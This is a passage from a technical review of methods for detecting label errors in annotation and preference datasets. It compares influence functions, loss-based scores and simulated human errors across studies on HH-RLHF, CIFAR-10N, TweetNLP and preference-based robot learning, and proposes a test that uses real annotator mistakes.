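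For estimating an annotator's error rate alone, few methods are better than checking a sample of their labels. Under the assumptions above, 400 influence scores estimate the error rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the annotator is wrong 10% of the time, an expert can get the same precision by checking 36 randomly chosen labels, since √(0.1 × 0.9/36) = 0.05. But influence scores need only one small reference set for all annotators, while checking 36 labels from each of 100 annotators would take 3,600 expert judgements. A sensible plan might be to use annotators' average influence scores to decide whose labels to check first.

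De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use influence by labeler for almost the opposite purpose. They want to know when experts agree, in records where only one expert judged each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and pick out the cases where it is at least 95% confident. Such confidence could come from one prolific expert who always decides the same way. To rule this out, they compute each expert's average influence on the prediction:

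influence of expert h on a prediction P = −(1/m) ∇Pᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ

where m is the number of cases that expert h judged, the sum runs over those cases, and H is the curvature of the total training loss. They count the experts as consistent if many of them push the prediction in the same direction, or if none has any noticeable influence on it. In those cases they train a final model on the experts' decisions, and elsewhere they train it on recorded outcomes.

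The test used real emergency-room data and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. In some simulations, the experts wrongly turned women away. The AUC measures how well the final model identifies patients who need priority.

| Simulated bias | Trained on outcomes only | Trained on all expert decisions | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
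| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method worked when only some experts were biased. It also worked when every expert was biased only some of the time, because their decisions were then too unpredictable to pass the 95% threshold. It failed when every expert was always biased, because it treated their shared prejudice as expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that we can't distinguish a shared error from shared knowledge from the decisions alone. They suggest checking whether the method changes how often different groups get priority. In the failed simulation, the gap between women's and men's rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the others. A large shift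 is a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that the method has corrected an older injustice.

### When the outlier is a person with different values

Averaging scores by annotator finds people who differ from the standard, whether or not they are making mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the pairs contain two correct answers, one short and one detailed. Nearly all the annotators prefer detail, as do the people who labelled the references, but one annotator sincerely prefers short answers. Of this person's 400 labels, 40 conflict with the references, so under the earlier assumptions their average score is two standard errors out, the same as for an annotator who made 40 careless mistakes.

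Averaging makes this risk greater than it is for single labels. At an AUC of 0.76, a check of single labels would miss many of the 40, but the annotator's average stands out. If the developer then drops the annotator, the dataset also loses the other 360 labels. If people from one country or age group tend to share the preference, dropping everyone with a high average could remove most of that group. The statistical correction for testing many annotators does not prevent this, because the difference is real and more data will only make it clearer.

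Which workers look like a problem depends on the reference set. In MultiNLI, workers whose examples helped the model on fiction, face-to-face conversation and texts about the 9/11 attacks tended to hurt it on government documents, letters and travel guides, and vice versa. A reference set of letters would therefore have favoured different workers from a reference set of fiction. Koh and colleagues used a simple model that was right only half the time on a three-way task, so part of this pattern may come from the model's limitations.

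De-Arteaga and colleagues' method has a related weakness. If only two annotators label the Swahili prompts, they will probably have most of the influence on predictions for those prompts. The method would then treat their judgements as individual quirks, although they may be the only people in the project who can read the responses.

A developer who wants to represent users' tastes can reduce the problem by keeping the disagreement in the reference set. In the influence formula for alike pairs, every score is proportional to ρ − τ, the difference between the training labels and the reference labels. If 10% of both sets favour short answers, the difference is zero and no annotator is penalised for either preference. If 20% of the reference labels favour short answers, training labels for short answers count as helpful because there are too few of them. Using one majority label per reference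 pair would hide this disagreement. Before dropping an annotator, the developer can also ask them to review some of their high-scoring labels, as the annotators in VariErr did with their own explanations.

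## Tests that use human errors instead of random flips

To test a detector on people's mistakes, a researcher has to know which labels are mistakes, and checking a whole dataset takes a lot of work. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found human errors with less work by using existing labels. Many datasets already have labels of two qualities, such as individual crowdworkers' labels and a final set from experts. Where the two differ, the worse label is a human error that a researcher can copy into a clean version of the dataset. Chong and colleagues did this in three ways.

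| Method | Labels copied in | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting label | a random selection of labels that differ from the final ones | weak quality control |
| Dissenting worker | every differing label from one random annotator, then from another, until there are enough errors | annotators with gaps in their training |
| Crowd majority | the crowd's vote, wherever it differs from the final label | errors that most of the crowd shares |

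Their main test used TweetNLP, a set of 26,435 words and symbols from tweets. Seventeen experts had marked each one's part of speech, and crowdworkers later labelled them again. The researchers put various kinds of error into the data, fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the result, and compared its losses on wrong and correct labels. The table gives the distance between the two sets of losses, which is how far the losses on wrong labels would have to move, on average, to match those on correct labels.

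| Kind of error | Distance |
|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 5.62 |
| Random errors whose rate depends on the true class | 5.23 |
| Dissenting labels | 4.02 |
| Dissenting workers | 3.44 |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 |

Losses on random flips were separate from losses on correct labels, while losses on human errors overlapped them. In a film review dataset, the distance from the losses on correct labels was 5.04 for uniform flips and 2.67 for real errors that crowdworkers had confirmed. The real errors included only those that detectors had flagged, so errors with a low loss are probably missing and the true distance for real errors may be smaller.

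### Worker errors and crowd errors

Chong and colleagues then ranked labels by loss to see how many errors were near the top. They scored labels that the model had not trained on. For comparison, they applied confident learning to a small network without a pretrained language model. Confident learning adjusts a model's probabilities for how often each class gets mislabelled. The scores below are average precision, for which the chance level equals the error rate.

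| Test data | Main source of errors | Chance level | Small network with confident learning | Pretrained model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP | dissenting workers | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| SNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another | minority votes in three-to-two splits | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| TweetNLP | crowd majority | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

(In the first two rows, a fifth of the errors are randomly chosen dissenting labels. SNLI has no worker codes, so the researchers used three-to-two splits as a substitute for dissenting workers.)

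The two TweetNLP tests differ more after accounting for chance. The score of 0.66 for worker errors is 64% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while the score of 0.48 for crowd errors is only 35% of the way. When the researchers flagged as many labels as there were errors, 65% of the flags were right for worker errors and 47% for crowd errors. If the losses follow two bell curves of equal width, these figures imply AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.77, respectively.

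The pretrained model more than doubled average precision on worker errors but added little on crowd errors. A stronger model is better at language but also better at learning the crowd's habits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the crowd-majority data had four times as many errors, which also made the training labels worse. Detection of crowd errors was still better than chance, possibly because most labels on similar words were right even though the majority was wrong about each misjudged word.

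Chong and colleagues used an ensemble of three pretrained models to flag the 1,310 most suspicious labels in a set of film reviews, then had five crowdworkers check each one. For 909 of the labels (69%), no majority supported the original. A majority agreed on a different label for 328 of these, a quarter of all those flagged. The other 581 had no majority for any label, so many of the 909 apparent errors may be reviews that sensible people read differently.

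### When measured accuracy rises and true accuracy falls

Chong and colleagues also added errors to TweetNLP at eight rates, up to 20%, and tested the resulting models on both noisy and clean labels. Uniform flips hardly affected true accuracy. With the harder kinds of human error, accuracy on the noisy test labels seemed to increase while true accuracy fell steadily.

Suppose 30% of the labels on one kind of item are wrong in both the training and test data. A model that learns the majority label is always right on these items, but its measured accuracy is only 70%. If 70% of the labels are wrong, the model learns the wrong answer and is always wrong, but its measured accuracy is still 70%. If 90% are wrong, its measured accuracy rises to 90%. Uniform flips don't have this effect because the model can't predict which test labels are wrong.

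In one experiment, the models trained on worker errors and on crowd errors both had a measured accuracy of 89.3%, but their true accuracies were 92.8% and 82.0%, respectively. A developer with only the noisy labels couldn't have told which model was better.

In the first case, correcting the most suspicious test labels raised measured accuracy to 92.9%, close to the true accuracy of 93.0%. In the second, it lowered measured accuracy only to 88.5%, still 6.5 points above the true accuracy. Wrong labels inflate the score when the model repeats the crowd's mistake, and a ranking by loss puts those labels near the bottom.

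### Whether rankings of methods carry over

A developer choosing a detector may care less about exact scores than about whether the best method on random flips is also the best on human errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared 25 scoring methods on both kinds of error. For each method, the study flagged as many labels as there were errors and reported the share of errors the method missed.

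Their artificial errors were either symmetric noise, which changes a label to any other class at random, or pairflip noise, which always changes a given class to the same other class. The human errors came from CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people labelled each image. One set of its labels takes the majority vote, and another uses a wrong label whenever any of the three people gave one. Clothing1M and Food-101N also have real errors, but these come mostly from collecting labels automatically on the web.

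| Score | CIFAR-10, symmetric (20% wrong) | CIFAR-10, pairflip (20%) | CIFAR-10N, majority (9%) | CIFAR-10N, worst label (40%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the last epoch | 9.0% | 13.3% | 33.9% | 15.8% | 32.3% | 43.8% |
| Average loss over training | 7.5% | 15.6% | 26.3% | 17.2% | 32.1% | 36.2% |
| Average margin over training | 7.1% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 13.1% | 29.1% | 37.7% |
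| Share of epochs in which the model disagrees with the label | 7.6% | 5.6% | 23.8% | 12.8% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 7.2% | 6.1% | 23.4% | 12.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Random order | 80% | 80% | 91% | 60% | 62% | 81% |

Success rates on random flips don't carry over to human errors. When half of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, the last of these scores missed 5.7% of the errors. It missed over twice as many in the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% human errors, using the same images and the same type of network.

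Rankings on symmetric noise partly carry over to human errors. Across all 25 methods, the ranking on symmetric noise has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking on the majority labels of CIFAR-10N, and about 0.6 with the ranking on the worst labels. Some of this agreement comes from a few methods that do badly in every test. Average loss fell from third on symmetric noise to 15th on the worst human labels, and a method that clusters examples by loss fell from eighth to last.

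Pairflip noise also changes how the scores rank, although it too picks the examples to mislabel at random. On CIFAR-100, with an error rate of 20%, the final loss missed 13% of symmetric errors and 49% of pairflip errors. The margin of the averaged probabilities missed 9% and 18%. This score ranked near the top in every setting, and Pickler and colleagues recommend it when the type of error is unknown.

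Margin and loss rank labels the same way for preference pairs, so the useful part of that advice is averaging. All of the benchmark's scores use only the network's outputs during ordinary training, so the benchmark doesn't show how gradient-based attribution would have ranked.

One class in Clothing1M had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better on it than a random order. With only two classes, so many wrong labels would normally have reversed the ranking, but these may have been spread over many of the 14 classes.

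The effect of error type seems clearer in *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with images, text, tables and time series. *AQuA* tested four detectors and reports that uniform noise was among the easiest to find, while noise that depended on the class or on the individual example was much harder. SimiFeat, the best detector overall, compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. It scored lower on noise that depended on the individual example than on uniform noise in all 16 datasets in the results.

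However, this is hard to interpret because the measure is an F1 score that gives weight to correct labels as well as wrong ones, averaged over error rates of 2, 10 and 40%. A detector that flagged nothing would score 75.8 on uniform noise. One of the four detectors, which uses the average margin, scored between 73.3 and 76.0 on every dataset with this noise. Its scores on instance-dependent noise were just as close together, around 69.5, which is roughly what flagging nothing would give if somewhat more labels were wrong. The lower scores may therefore be partly due to a higher error rate. *AQuA* also includes code for Chong and colleagues' three kinds of human error, but Goswami and colleagues left experiments with them for later.

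George and colleagues included self-influence, TracIn and another gradient method, AGRA, in their comparison of detectors. AGRA checks whether an example's gradient points in a different direction from the average gradient of other examples. They compared two sources of error:

1. Uniform noise, which gave 30% of examples a random label. With two classes, half of those labels are right by luck, so 15% are wrong.
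2. Automatic labelling rules, such as rules that look for certain words, combined by majority vote. Between 3% and 50% of the resulting labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

They removed the most suspicious examples, trained a new model on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data. Results were usually worse with rule errors than with uniform noise, and a detector's results on the two kinds of error in the same dataset were not clearly correlated.

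That is the most direct evidence against relying on random flips, and it covers attribution scores. Its main weakness is that the error rates differed between the two tests. The errors also came from rules instead of people, although a bad rule, like a shared error, repeats the same mistake on every example it matches. The benchmark measured the final model, which depends on both how many errors the detector finds and which correct examples it removes.

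### Human errors and simulated annotators

CIFAR-10N also shows that human errors cluster on particular images. On 40.2% of the images, at least one of the three people was wrong, and the majority vote was wrong on 9.0%. If everyone made mistakes independently and equally often on every image, the 40.2% figure would imply an individual error rate of 15.8%, and the majority would be wrong on at most 6.7% of images.

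This clustering could simply mean that some classes are harder than others. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, ran a comparison that helps to separate the two explanations. They used CIFAR-10H, which has around 50 human labels for each of 10,000 images, and tried to imitate those labels with simulated annotators:

1. Set aside about half of the clean training data and train several networks on it, varying the design, the length of training and other settings. These networks are the annotators, and weaker ones make more mistakes.
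2. Have each network label images that it hasn't seen.
3. Compare the share of labels that each image gets for each class with the shares in the human data.

The researchers made a second set of labels by random flipping, using the simulated annotators' rates of confusion between classes. Cat-dog mix-ups were therefore equally common in both sets, but only the simulated annotators' mistakes depended on the picture. The table shows the average distance from the human labels, where 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. They raised the human error rate to match by repeating the wrong labels.

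| Source of labels | 13% wrong | 22% wrong | 52% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.787 |
| Flips based on the class | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.766 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.742 |

The simulated annotators' errors were closest to people's at every error rate, so people's errors depend on the image as well as the class. But the distance was only 3 to 8% smaller than with class-based flips, so the networks evidently had trouble with different images than people did.

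Gu and colleagues also tested methods for training on noisy labels. Simulated annotators' errors tended to do more harm than the same number of random errors on two-class tasks, and less harm on tasks with more classes. Preference pairs have two classes, so tests with random flips may understate the harm that annotators' errors do.

A preference experiment could use small reward models as annotators. With one annotator, errors depend only on the pair being compared, which Dawson and Polikar describe as a special case of labeler-dependent noise. With several, errors also depend on the annotator. Chong and colleagues cite a warning that errors generated by a model may favour detectors built on similar models, which would make the results circular. A reward model may also lack the human bias toward confident prose.

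*Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* (2023) takes the cheaper approach of simulating annotators. It extends the usual method for generating instance-dependent noise to 300 annotators in three groups, with an average of two labels per example. The method still draws each example's flip rate at random, so on preference pairs the errors would again be unrelated to the text.

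### A proposed test for preference data

The dissenting-worker method could be adapted to preference data, though this is a proposal with no results yet. MultiPref is a suitable dataset because it has annotator codes and two of the four annotators on each pair are experts.

1. Choose the trusted labels. Keep the pairs on which both experts clearly prefer the same response, and use their choice. This removes many near-ties and differences in taste. Where a question has a checkable answer, someone should check it, since experts can be wrong together too.

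2. Collect the human errors from the two non-experts. If one of them disagrees with the experts and the other doesn't, count the label as a candidate annotator-specific error. If both choose the response that the experts rejected, count it as a candidate shared error. Some of the second kind will be coincidences. Two people who each err independently on 20% of pairs will both be wrong on 4%, so a sample should go to further non-experts.

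3. Make three noisy copies of the trusted dataset with the same number of errors. The first has uniform flips. The second has all the annotator-specific errors of one random worker, then of another, until there are enough. The third has the shared errors.

4. Train the same reward model on each copy, with several random seeds and the same settings. Choose the settings using clean labels.

5. Rank the labels in each copy by loss, self-influence and influence on a trusted reference set. Take the reference pairs from prompts that appear in none of the three copies.

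6. As a baseline, rank the labels by length difference alone, with the label whose chosen response is longest relative to the rejected one at the top.

In the third step, using only some of the shared errors would make them easier to find. Suppose 500 pairs contain a flattering wrong answer and non-experts misjudge 350 of them. If all 350 errors are copied in, the local error rate is 70%, and a detector that flags high-loss labels will flag the correct ones. The same detector will appear to work very well if only a random 100 are copied in, because the rate falls to 20%. It is better to keep every shared error and raise the number of errors in the other two copies to match. If there aren't enough annotator-specific errors, the experimenter can remove whole topics from the shared set, along with their pairs.

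The length baseline shows whether a detector has learned more than to suspect labels that favour longer responses. Suppose that the longer response is truly better in 60% of pairs, and that a simplified baseline flags every label that favours the longer response. On uniform flips its AUC is 0.40, worse than chance, because reversing a label usually makes the shorter response the winner. If every shared error favours the longer response, its AUC on those errors is 0.70. An influence function that also scores 0.70 on those errors has no advantage over counting words. A stricter test would compute the AUC only among labels that favour the longer response, where the simplified baseline scores 0.50.

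The experimenter should report results separately for the two kinds of human error. A detector that finds 90% of the annotator-specific errors and 10% of the shared ones would find 50% of the errors in an equal mixture, which is far from its rate on either kind. The results for each kind should include AUC, average precision next to its chance level, and the number of errors among the 100 top-ranked labels. With 400 errors in each copy, an AUC near 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.015, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods would be weak evidence that one is better.

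Comparing how the methods rank on the three copies would show how well success on random flips predicts success on human errors at the same error rate. Someone should also read the highest-ranked labels that count as false alarms, with the trusted label hidden, because some may be mistakes that both experts made.

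## Experiments on preference data

The test proposed above has no results yet, but several experiments cover parts of it. In the closest one, Min and colleagues planted two human-like biases in HH-RLHF, searched for them with influence functions, and then ran the same search on the original crowdworker labels.

### Planted length and flattery biases

For the length bias, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the dataset, selected a fifth of them, and made the longer response win in every selected pair. The longer response had already won in most of these pairs, so they reversed only 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total.

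For flattery, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how sycophantic each response was on a scale from 1 to 5. If annotators had chosen the less sycophantic response and the ratings differed by less than 1.5 points, the researchers reversed the label. This changed 4.17% of another 15,000 labels. In a check on 100 items, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.56, close to the 0.62 between two people.

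Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned as a reward model on each dataset, and every label's influence on a set of reference pairs was measured. The reference set for length contained 2,629 pairs from the validation data in which crowdworkers had chosen the shorter response. The set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which crowdworkers had chosen the less sycophantic response. Pairs were selected only by length or by sycophancy ratings, and nobody rechecked the labels.

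| Detector | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Flattery: AUC | Flattery: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the references | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the references | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Distance to the nearest references | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
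| Random order | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

Ranking by low confidence is the same as ranking by loss, so the second row is the usual method for a developer without trusted labels. Influence did much better, but to catch 80% of the planted length errors, a reviewer would still have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven of those would be a planted error. For flattery, that rises to about 7,800 pairs, with one planted error in every 16. Some of the other flagged pairs would be crowdworkers' own mistakes, so the share of actual errors would be higher.

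Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response was more helpful, and flagged labels that differed from the model's choice. At the same rate of false alarms, influence caught 5 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o and 26 more than Gemini. For flattery, the gaps were 15 and 12 points. Both language models date from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

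The method needed few reference pairs, with its AUC levelling off at about 50 for length and 100 for flattery. This is encouraging for a developer on a small budget, but it is also what one would expect if the references contained only one simple pattern, such as a preference for the shorter response.

### A detector of errors or of long answers

Every planted length error favours the longer response, and every reference favours the shorter one. A detector could therefore score well by flagging labels that favour the longer response, without measuring response quality.

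Min and colleagues conclude from a control experiment that the influence scores may depend more on verbosity than on quality. They replaced the references with the other 3,492 validation pairs, in which crowdworkers had chosen the longer response, and the AUC fell to 0.202. The same crowdworkers provided these labels, and there is no obvious reason to think they are worse. If influence had been measuring quality, correct labels of either kind should have kept the AUC above 0.5, but the ranking almost exactly reversed. They say that a mixture of both kinds of reference still works, though less well.

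The longer response won in 57% of the validation pairs. If the training pairs were similar before the reversals, about 61% of the unreversed labels favour the longer response, as do all of the planted errors. Flagging every label that favours the longer response would then give an AUC of about 0.69, or about 0.64 if short responses won less often in the training data, as the number of reversals suggests. Word counts alone would thus beat all the other baselines in the table, and they account for much of the 0.80.

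To reach an AUC of 0.80, influence scores must have ranked planted errors above correct labels that favor longer responses at least 67% of the time, compared with 50% for length alone. The information beyond length need not be about quality, because influence scores also have larger magnitudes for labels that the model disagrees with. Length and disagreement together could produce an AUC of 0.80, and they would also produce 0.20 when the references point in the opposite direction.

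The reward models seem to have learned little about quality. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the most harmful scores, retrained, and reported accuracy on both kinds of validation pair. The last column combines their figures.

| Training labels | Accuracy where the shorter response won | Accuracy where the longer response won | All validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47% |
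| After reversing the worst 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% | 49% |
| After reversing the worst 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49% |

The model in the last row picked the shorter response in 58.5% of the pairs where crowdworkers preferred it and in 58.2% of the pairs where they didn't, so its choices were practically unrelated to theirs. This is strange, since a simple regression on features predicts HH-RLHF labels about 71% of the time, and there may be a mistake in the published figures. If the figures are correct, the cleaning moved the models towards short responses and hardly improved their ability to identify the preferred response. The gain in the first column is also weaker evidence of improvement, because those pairs were used as references to decide which labels to reverse.

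The same calculation is more favourable for flattery. Reversing the worst 6.26% of labels raised accuracy from 64% to 70% across all 321 validation pairs, slightly above the 68% of a model trained on the original labels. But accuracy fell from 74% to 68% on the pairs where crowdworkers had chosen the more sycophantic response.

Reward models also tend to score responses by length when their labels are poor. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF with increasing fractions of the labels swapped at random. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, at which point the labels contain no information about preferences. So even uniform flips can leave a model with a length bias, and an influence function computed from that model will depend on what the model has learned, including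 that bias.

Min and colleagues also tried 145 references from HelpSteer2, again choosing pairs in which the better response was shorter, but the AUC was only 0.620. If the method detected only length, these references should have worked about as well as those from HH-RLHF. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, so the reward model may represent length differently there, or the original references may have conveyed something about HH-RLHF's content besides length. Either way, a developer can't assume that trusted pairs from one dataset will work on another.

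### Mistakes in the original labels

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the original, unaltered HH-RLHF labels. Min and colleagues trained on these labels and selected the 100 scored as most harmful. Four people then chose the more helpful and honest response in each of those pairs, and in 100 random pairs, without seeing the labels.

| Pairs | Label judged wrong | Label judged right | Tie |
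|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, references favouring short responses | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 from the same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100, references favouring less flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 from the same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. In one of the flagged pairs, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The crowdworker preferred a long response about a jump-start app over a short one that suggests roadside assistance.

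A fairer comparison would have used random pairs in which the longer response won, but the figures allow a rough estimate. About 57 of 100 random pairs should have a longer winner. If all 13 wrong labels in the random sample were among them, the error rate for labels favouring length would be 23%, about half the 47% in the top 100. Ranking by influence therefore seems to do more than select pairs with longer winners.

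Length could still explain the result if the top 100 contains the most extreme differences in length, because judges who like brevity would then reject many of the labels. Two of the four judges had co-written the study. They didn't know the original labels, but they could see which response was longer and knew what the method was meant to find.

### An expert and a non-expert who weigh qualities differently

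In another experiment, Min and colleagues used influence to correct a labeller's priorities instead of individual labels. They took people's ratings of each HelpSteer2 response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and simulated two labellers who weigh these ratings differently. Alice, the expert, uses weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she cares most about correctness and marks down verbosity. One version of Bob, the non-expert, uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he likes complicated, wordy responses. Alice labels 432 pairs and Bob labels 8,218. Before the correction, about 73% of Bob's labels match those Alice would have given.

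The correction works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Measure each label's influence on the loss for Alice's pairs.
3. Divide Bob's labels at the median score into a more harmful and a more helpful half.
4. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's four ratings from the chosen one's.
5. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two halves using these differences, and give its four weights to Bob.

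Averaged over five versions of Bob, agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, to about 89%. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 if their priorities are in the same proportions, rose by 0.45, from about 0.37 (calculated from Bob's starting weights) to about 0.82. Two methods based on distance from Alice's pairs made Bob worse.

Bob's errors are systematic, since the content of the responses determines them completely. Only 27% of his labels were wrong, so at least 46% of the labels in the "harmful" half must have been right. But a classifier fitted to 8,218 noisy scores can still detect what the wrong labels have in common, so the procedure doesn't need to identify them one by one. Fifty pairs from Alice were enough for this to work reasonably well.

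Real annotators are harder to correct than the simulated pair, who agree on how correct and how verbose each response is and disagree only about how much each quality matters. A real non-expert may not notice that the answer about the egg is wrong. The method also requires someone to name the relevant qualities and rate every response on them beforehand. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which suggests that much of Bob's improvement didn't carry over to the model.

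### References from the same annotators

Two studies from 2025 set aside part of their dataset as a reference set, which takes less work than checking labels. But if the references share the annotators' mistakes, the difference ρ − τ from the earlier formula is close to zero, and influence reveals little or nothing about those mistakes.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used about 8,500 of OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model with a billion parameters, measured each label's average influence on 100 random validation pairs, removed the most harmful labels and retrained. The best result came from removing 10%, which raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy figure is also about 1.5 points. The model did about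 as well with 15% less data as with all of it.

They also left out the original posts to save computation. A reward model given only the summaries can't be used to check their accuracy, so it could hardly have helped detect labels that favoured summaries that were confident but wrong. A simpler score that ignores curvature was no better than random removal at finding harmful labels, although it was the better of the two at finding helpful ones.

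In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at both ends of the ranking. They scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, against 3,000 other pairs from the same dataset. They then divided the training pairs into thirds by score and continued DPO training on each third separately.

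Training on the third of the pairs with the worst scores made the model worse, as expected. Training on the third with the best scores helped at first, but then the loss on test pairs began to rise. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily. The researchers think subjective labels make the validation pairs an imperfect guide, so a model trained on the pairs that match them most closely learns the validation pairs' quirks. They recommend discarding the pairs with the best and worst scores.

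They also found that influence was closely related to the model's own margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for one of their two models. Labels that the model already agreed with tended to count as helpful. This is to be expected when references and training labels come from the same source, and it means that influence can have the same weakness as loss where most similar labels are wrong.

### Teachers programmed to make mistakes

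Methods that don't use influence functions must also handle reversed labels, and they often use simple tests to identify them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps every label that matches the model's ranking of the responses at full weight and adjusts only those that contradict it. In experiments with 10 to 30% of labels reversed, the resulting chatbot beat one trained with standard DPO on clean labels.

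The paper also gives a limit on what any method can recover from one label per pair. Its own method can identify reversed labels only where the true lead exceeds roughly log n, where n is the number of pairs. The Bradley-Terry model helps explain this limit, because it predicts that a response trailing by five points will still win 0.7% of the time. Among 15,000 such pairs, there would be about 100 correctly labeled upsets, and a reversed label would look just like one of them. The expected number of upsets falls below one only when the lead exceeds log 15,000, or 9.6 points.

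Researchers can study errors that depend on content by having a program supply the labels. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) does this with simulated robots that learn to walk or run. A scripted teacher compares two clips of movement by their true reward. A reward model learns from the teacher's labels, and the robot learns to get high scores from the reward model. The researchers made the teacher mislabel 10 to 40% of pairs under various rules. They then used RIME, a loss-based detector that treats labels as suspect when they are far from the reward model's predictions.

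The table shows the robots' final reward with 30% of labels wrong.

| Where the teacher makes mistakes | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (uniform flips) | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Clips that differ in the forces on the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Clips that the reward model scores almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with similar movements and similar scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

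Uniform flips did the most damage to Walker and the least to the other two robots. The figures are averages of five runs that varied a lot, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but two are hard to explain that way. Mistakes on clips with nearly equal scores cut HalfCheetah's reward from 473 to 182, and mistakes linked to joint forces left Walker with a reward of 625 instead of 363. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can detect mistakes linked to joint forces because the affected clips share a feature.

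They also designed errors to evade the filter by reversing labels where the reward model already favoured the wrong answer. At a 40% error rate, the reward on HalfCheetah was 26 with these errors, compared with 309 with uniform flips. On Walker, however, the reward was higher with these errors than with uniform ones. The comparison also included three algorithms with no filter, and RIME did not perform best in most settings.

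The experiment measures how well the robots perform, which depends on how much harm the errors do as well as on how many the filter finds. Errors on nearly identical pairs do little harm, and the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shows why:

∇ℓ = −(1 − p) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

Here p is the model's probability for the recorded label. If the model represents two responses almost identically, the two gradients on the right nearly cancel, and the label has little effect on the parameters, whichever response it favors. For example, suppose a reward model's only parameter is the reward it gives per 100 words, and p is 0.5. A wrong label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.05 if the responses differ by 10 words and 1.5 if they differ by 300, so one error of the second kind has as much effect as 30 of the first.

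In one experiment, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The model gave the wrong label 45.8% of the time, but the final reward was −201, compared with −2,237 for uniform flips at the same rate. Most of its mistakes were on images that looked alike, so the reward model could still learn from the clearer ones. In a harder soccer task, where the error rate was 46.3%, the robot learned nothing useful.

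Influence scores contain the same gradient, so they also rank errors on near-identical pairs low. This ranking suits a developer who wants a better model, but the low-ranked errors will count as misses in a test that measures how many errors are recovered. Responses that look alike can also differ in quality. For example, two answers about the egg might differ only in "five" and "ten", and the wrong label would then matter to the cook even if it barely changed the reward model.

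### Judging a cleaning method by the model it produces

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning real preference data. These datasets have no true labels, so Yeh and Li cleaned each one, trained Llama-3-8B on it with DPO, and measured the quality of the resulting chatbot. They acknowledge that this test can't show how many errors a method found or how many correct labels it removed.

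One method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and averages how much higher they score the chosen response than the rejected one. It treats the labels with the lowest averages as suspect, so it is close to ranking by loss. Another method uses six publicly available reward models and treats a label as suspect if most of them score the rejected response higher. The table gives the average score of the chatbots' responses according to a separate reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

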